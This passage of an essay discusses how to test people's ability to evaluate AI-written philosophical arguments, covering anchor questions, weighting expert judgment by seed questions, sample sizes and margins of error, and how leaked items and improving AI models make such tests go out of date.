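Many of the questions involve copies of an AI model or predictions of its own behaviour, so the tester would have to rewrite them for human readers. AI systems already answer nearly all of them correctly. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, got 98% in August 2026. Readers who can consult an AI could copy its answers, so the questions are only useful for testing readers who work without one.

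### Trusting readers who get the provable questions right

Anchor items might also help with disputed arguments. Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI, for using AI to answer philosophical questions. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, such as giving a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases or preferring simple theories. The developers would see which AI does best on questions they can check, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust its answers to questions they can't.

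Shulman's proposal is about AIs, but a tester could extend it to human readers. The tester would give everyone the same anchor items and disputed arguments, then put more weight on the verdicts of readers who did well on the anchor items. For example, if utilitarians and Kantians disagree about 40 arguments, and the Kantians do clearly better on the anchor items, that would be some reason to side with them.

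Risk analysts already do something like this with human experts. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts estimate quantities that nobody knows yet, such as how far melting ice will raise the sea level. They also answer "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The analysts then combine the experts' estimates, giving more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions.

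*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that weighting experts in this way beat a simple average in 42 of 49 studies. The weighted estimates were slightly less well calibrated, but their greater precision made up for it.

They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 studies, whereas luck alone should have produced that result in only two or three.

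This is good evidence that some experts are persistently better than others, and that a few known answers can identify them. However, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about. Researchers usually have to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest, so the studies show that skill carries over from one seed question to another. Cooke also helped write both of these favourable papers, while earlier reviews by other researchers had mixed results, which Colson and Cooke blame partly on a biased method.

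Philosophy requires more extrapolation from the questions with known answers. A seed question about volcanoes is much like the other questions about volcanoes, but a calculation about Newcomb's problem may have little in common with a dispute about what we owe the dead. Bentham's Bulldog raises this objection to Shulman's plan, arguing that checkable questions may mostly reward people for finding simple theories that fit the data, while moral questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A reader with excellent logic and poor moral intuitions would then do very well on the anchor items and badly on the ethical arguments.

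*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* says Williamson sees philosophy as a non-natural science like mathematics. If he is right, the objection is less worrying, because it would be surprising if the skills didn't carry over at all.

In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that AI models with greater general ability also tended to be better at rating philosophical critiques. But letting the models reason at length before answering usually didn't help, even though reasoning models had made rapid progress in mathematics and coding. It is unclear how much of this applies to people.

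In the comments on the Forethought site, one commenter suggested addressing the objection by adjusting for the differences between the two kinds of question. Bentham's Bulldog replied that developers should also test the AIs on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. The original post gives examples of things philosophers plausibly know, including that logical positivism is false and that average utilitarianism is not the right moral theory. The commenter thought adding such questions was an improvement but not enough, because we should also ask whether an AI's basic standards of reasoning are plausible in themselves.

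For human readers, these confident cases would bring back the problem that anchor items are supposed to avoid, because a reader who defends average utilitarianism would lose marks for disagreeing with the testers. It would be safer to test in steps how far the skill carries over. The tester picks the readers who do best on provable questions about decision theory, then checks whether they also find more of the planted flaws in arguments about ethics. If they don't, there is little reason to trust their opinions on disputed ethical arguments. If they do, the case for trusting them is stronger, though the tester would still be guessing that the skill carries over to disputed arguments.

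### How much testing is enough?

All these checks take a lot of reading. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At 10 minutes each, 40 arguments take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If a reader judges 75% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points either way, so the reader's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%.

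This is too imprecise to certify readers. If the pass mark is 70%, a reader whose true accuracy is 75% will fail about 18% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 65% will pass about 31% of the time. The test could still identify readers who are very good or who do little better than guessing.

It is much easier to compare groups, because the errors of individual readers partly cancel out. The last column of this table assumes that readers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points:

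| Arguments per reader | Time per reader | Margin for one reader | Margin for the difference between two groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 h 20 min | ±19 | ±4.9 |
| 40 | 6 h 40 min | ±13 | ±4.1 |
| 100 | 16 h 40 min | ±8 | ±3.6 |
| 264 | 44 h | ±5 | ±3.3 |

On the same assumption, a test with 40 arguments has a reliability of about 0.58. Testers often want at least 0.9 before they make decisions about individuals. Reaching that would take the 264 arguments in the last row. Few people would read that many carefully, and those who did might be tired or bored much of the time.

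When testing groups, adding readers is better than giving each reader more arguments. Two groups of 200 who read 20 arguments each would have a margin of about ±2.5 points and need about 1,330 hours of reading in total, compared with 1,670 for two groups of 50 who read 100 each. The tester should give different readers different selections from a large collection, since a result based on the same 20 arguments might not hold for others.

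A tester could therefore find out whether a course in logic helps people evaluate AI-written arguments. Two groups of 50 people, with 40 arguments each, would usually be enough to detect an improvement of six points. But if the course includes practice on planted flaws, students may only get better at spotting planted flaws. The tester should also measure the improvement with a different design, such as comparing the students' judgments with an expert panel's.

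Checking convergent and discriminant validity costs more. In the invented table, planted-flaw scores have a correlation of 0.45 with panel scores and 0.30 with reasoning-puzzle scores. The tester would need about 210 readers for that gap to reach two standard errors. If each reader judged 40 arguments in each of the three designs, the philosophy tests alone would take 20 hours per reader, or 4,200 hours in total. Paying readers $30 an hour would cost $126,000, not including payments to experts. The rationality study had 331 participants, so a sample this large is possible, but its tests were much shorter.

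### Why the tests go out of date

Even a well-checked test won't stay accurate for long, because readers learn which kinds of flaws to expect, especially if they retake the test or train for it. They may remember that equivocations often involve the word "free", or that an argument with an unusually precise last sentence is probably sound. Their scores then go up even though they haven't become better at reading other arguments.

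Items can also leak. If someone posts the arguments online, readers can look up the answers, and an AI trained on the page may recognise the arguments. LMCA, the collection of expert-rated critiques, reduces this risk because it is not public, and Epoch AI notes that researchers must request access.

The tester can look for leaks by repeating some old arguments in each new version of the test. Suppose last year's readers judged 75% of these arguments correctly. If this year's readers also get 75% on them but only 62% on the new arguments, the new ones are probably harder. If they instead get 90% on the old arguments and 62% on the new ones, the tester should suspect that the old ones have leaked. Because repeated arguments can leak, the tester should keep replacing them and shouldn't rely on them alone to compare scores from one year to the next.

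Changes in the AI systems are harder to deal with. A reader with a d′ of 1.5 on one model's arguments and no bias towards either verdict will judge about 77% of them correctly. If a newer model makes subtler mistakes that halve the reader's d′, their accuracy will fall to about 65%, although the reader hasn't changed. Some shortcuts could even start to reduce accuracy. A reader who learned to distrust anything that sounded AI-written would have done well on LMCA, where AI-written critiques are mostly weak, but will do badly once AI systems write most of the strong critiques.

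Tests for AI models have the opposite problem. They become too easy as the models improve. Cooper and colleagues plan to drop benchmarks from their index when scores get too close to the maximum. DTBench has nearly reached that point, and in August 2026 they roughly estimated that LMCA would start to reach it in about a year.

Their way of finding difficult critiques could also help people who test human readers. They had AI models write a large number of critiques, asked their best AI judges to rate them, and made a final selection by hand from the critiques on which the judges disagreed. A tester could collect arguments from the newest models and look for those on which the readers with the best past scores disagree. Experts would then have to vet every argument again, since readers may disagree because an argument is subtle or because it is badly written.

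A result should therefore name the AI models that wrote the arguments and the date of the test. Someone who passed a test with arguments from 2025 models has shown that they could evaluate those arguments. They need to take a new version of the test before anyone relies on their judgement of arguments from the latest models.
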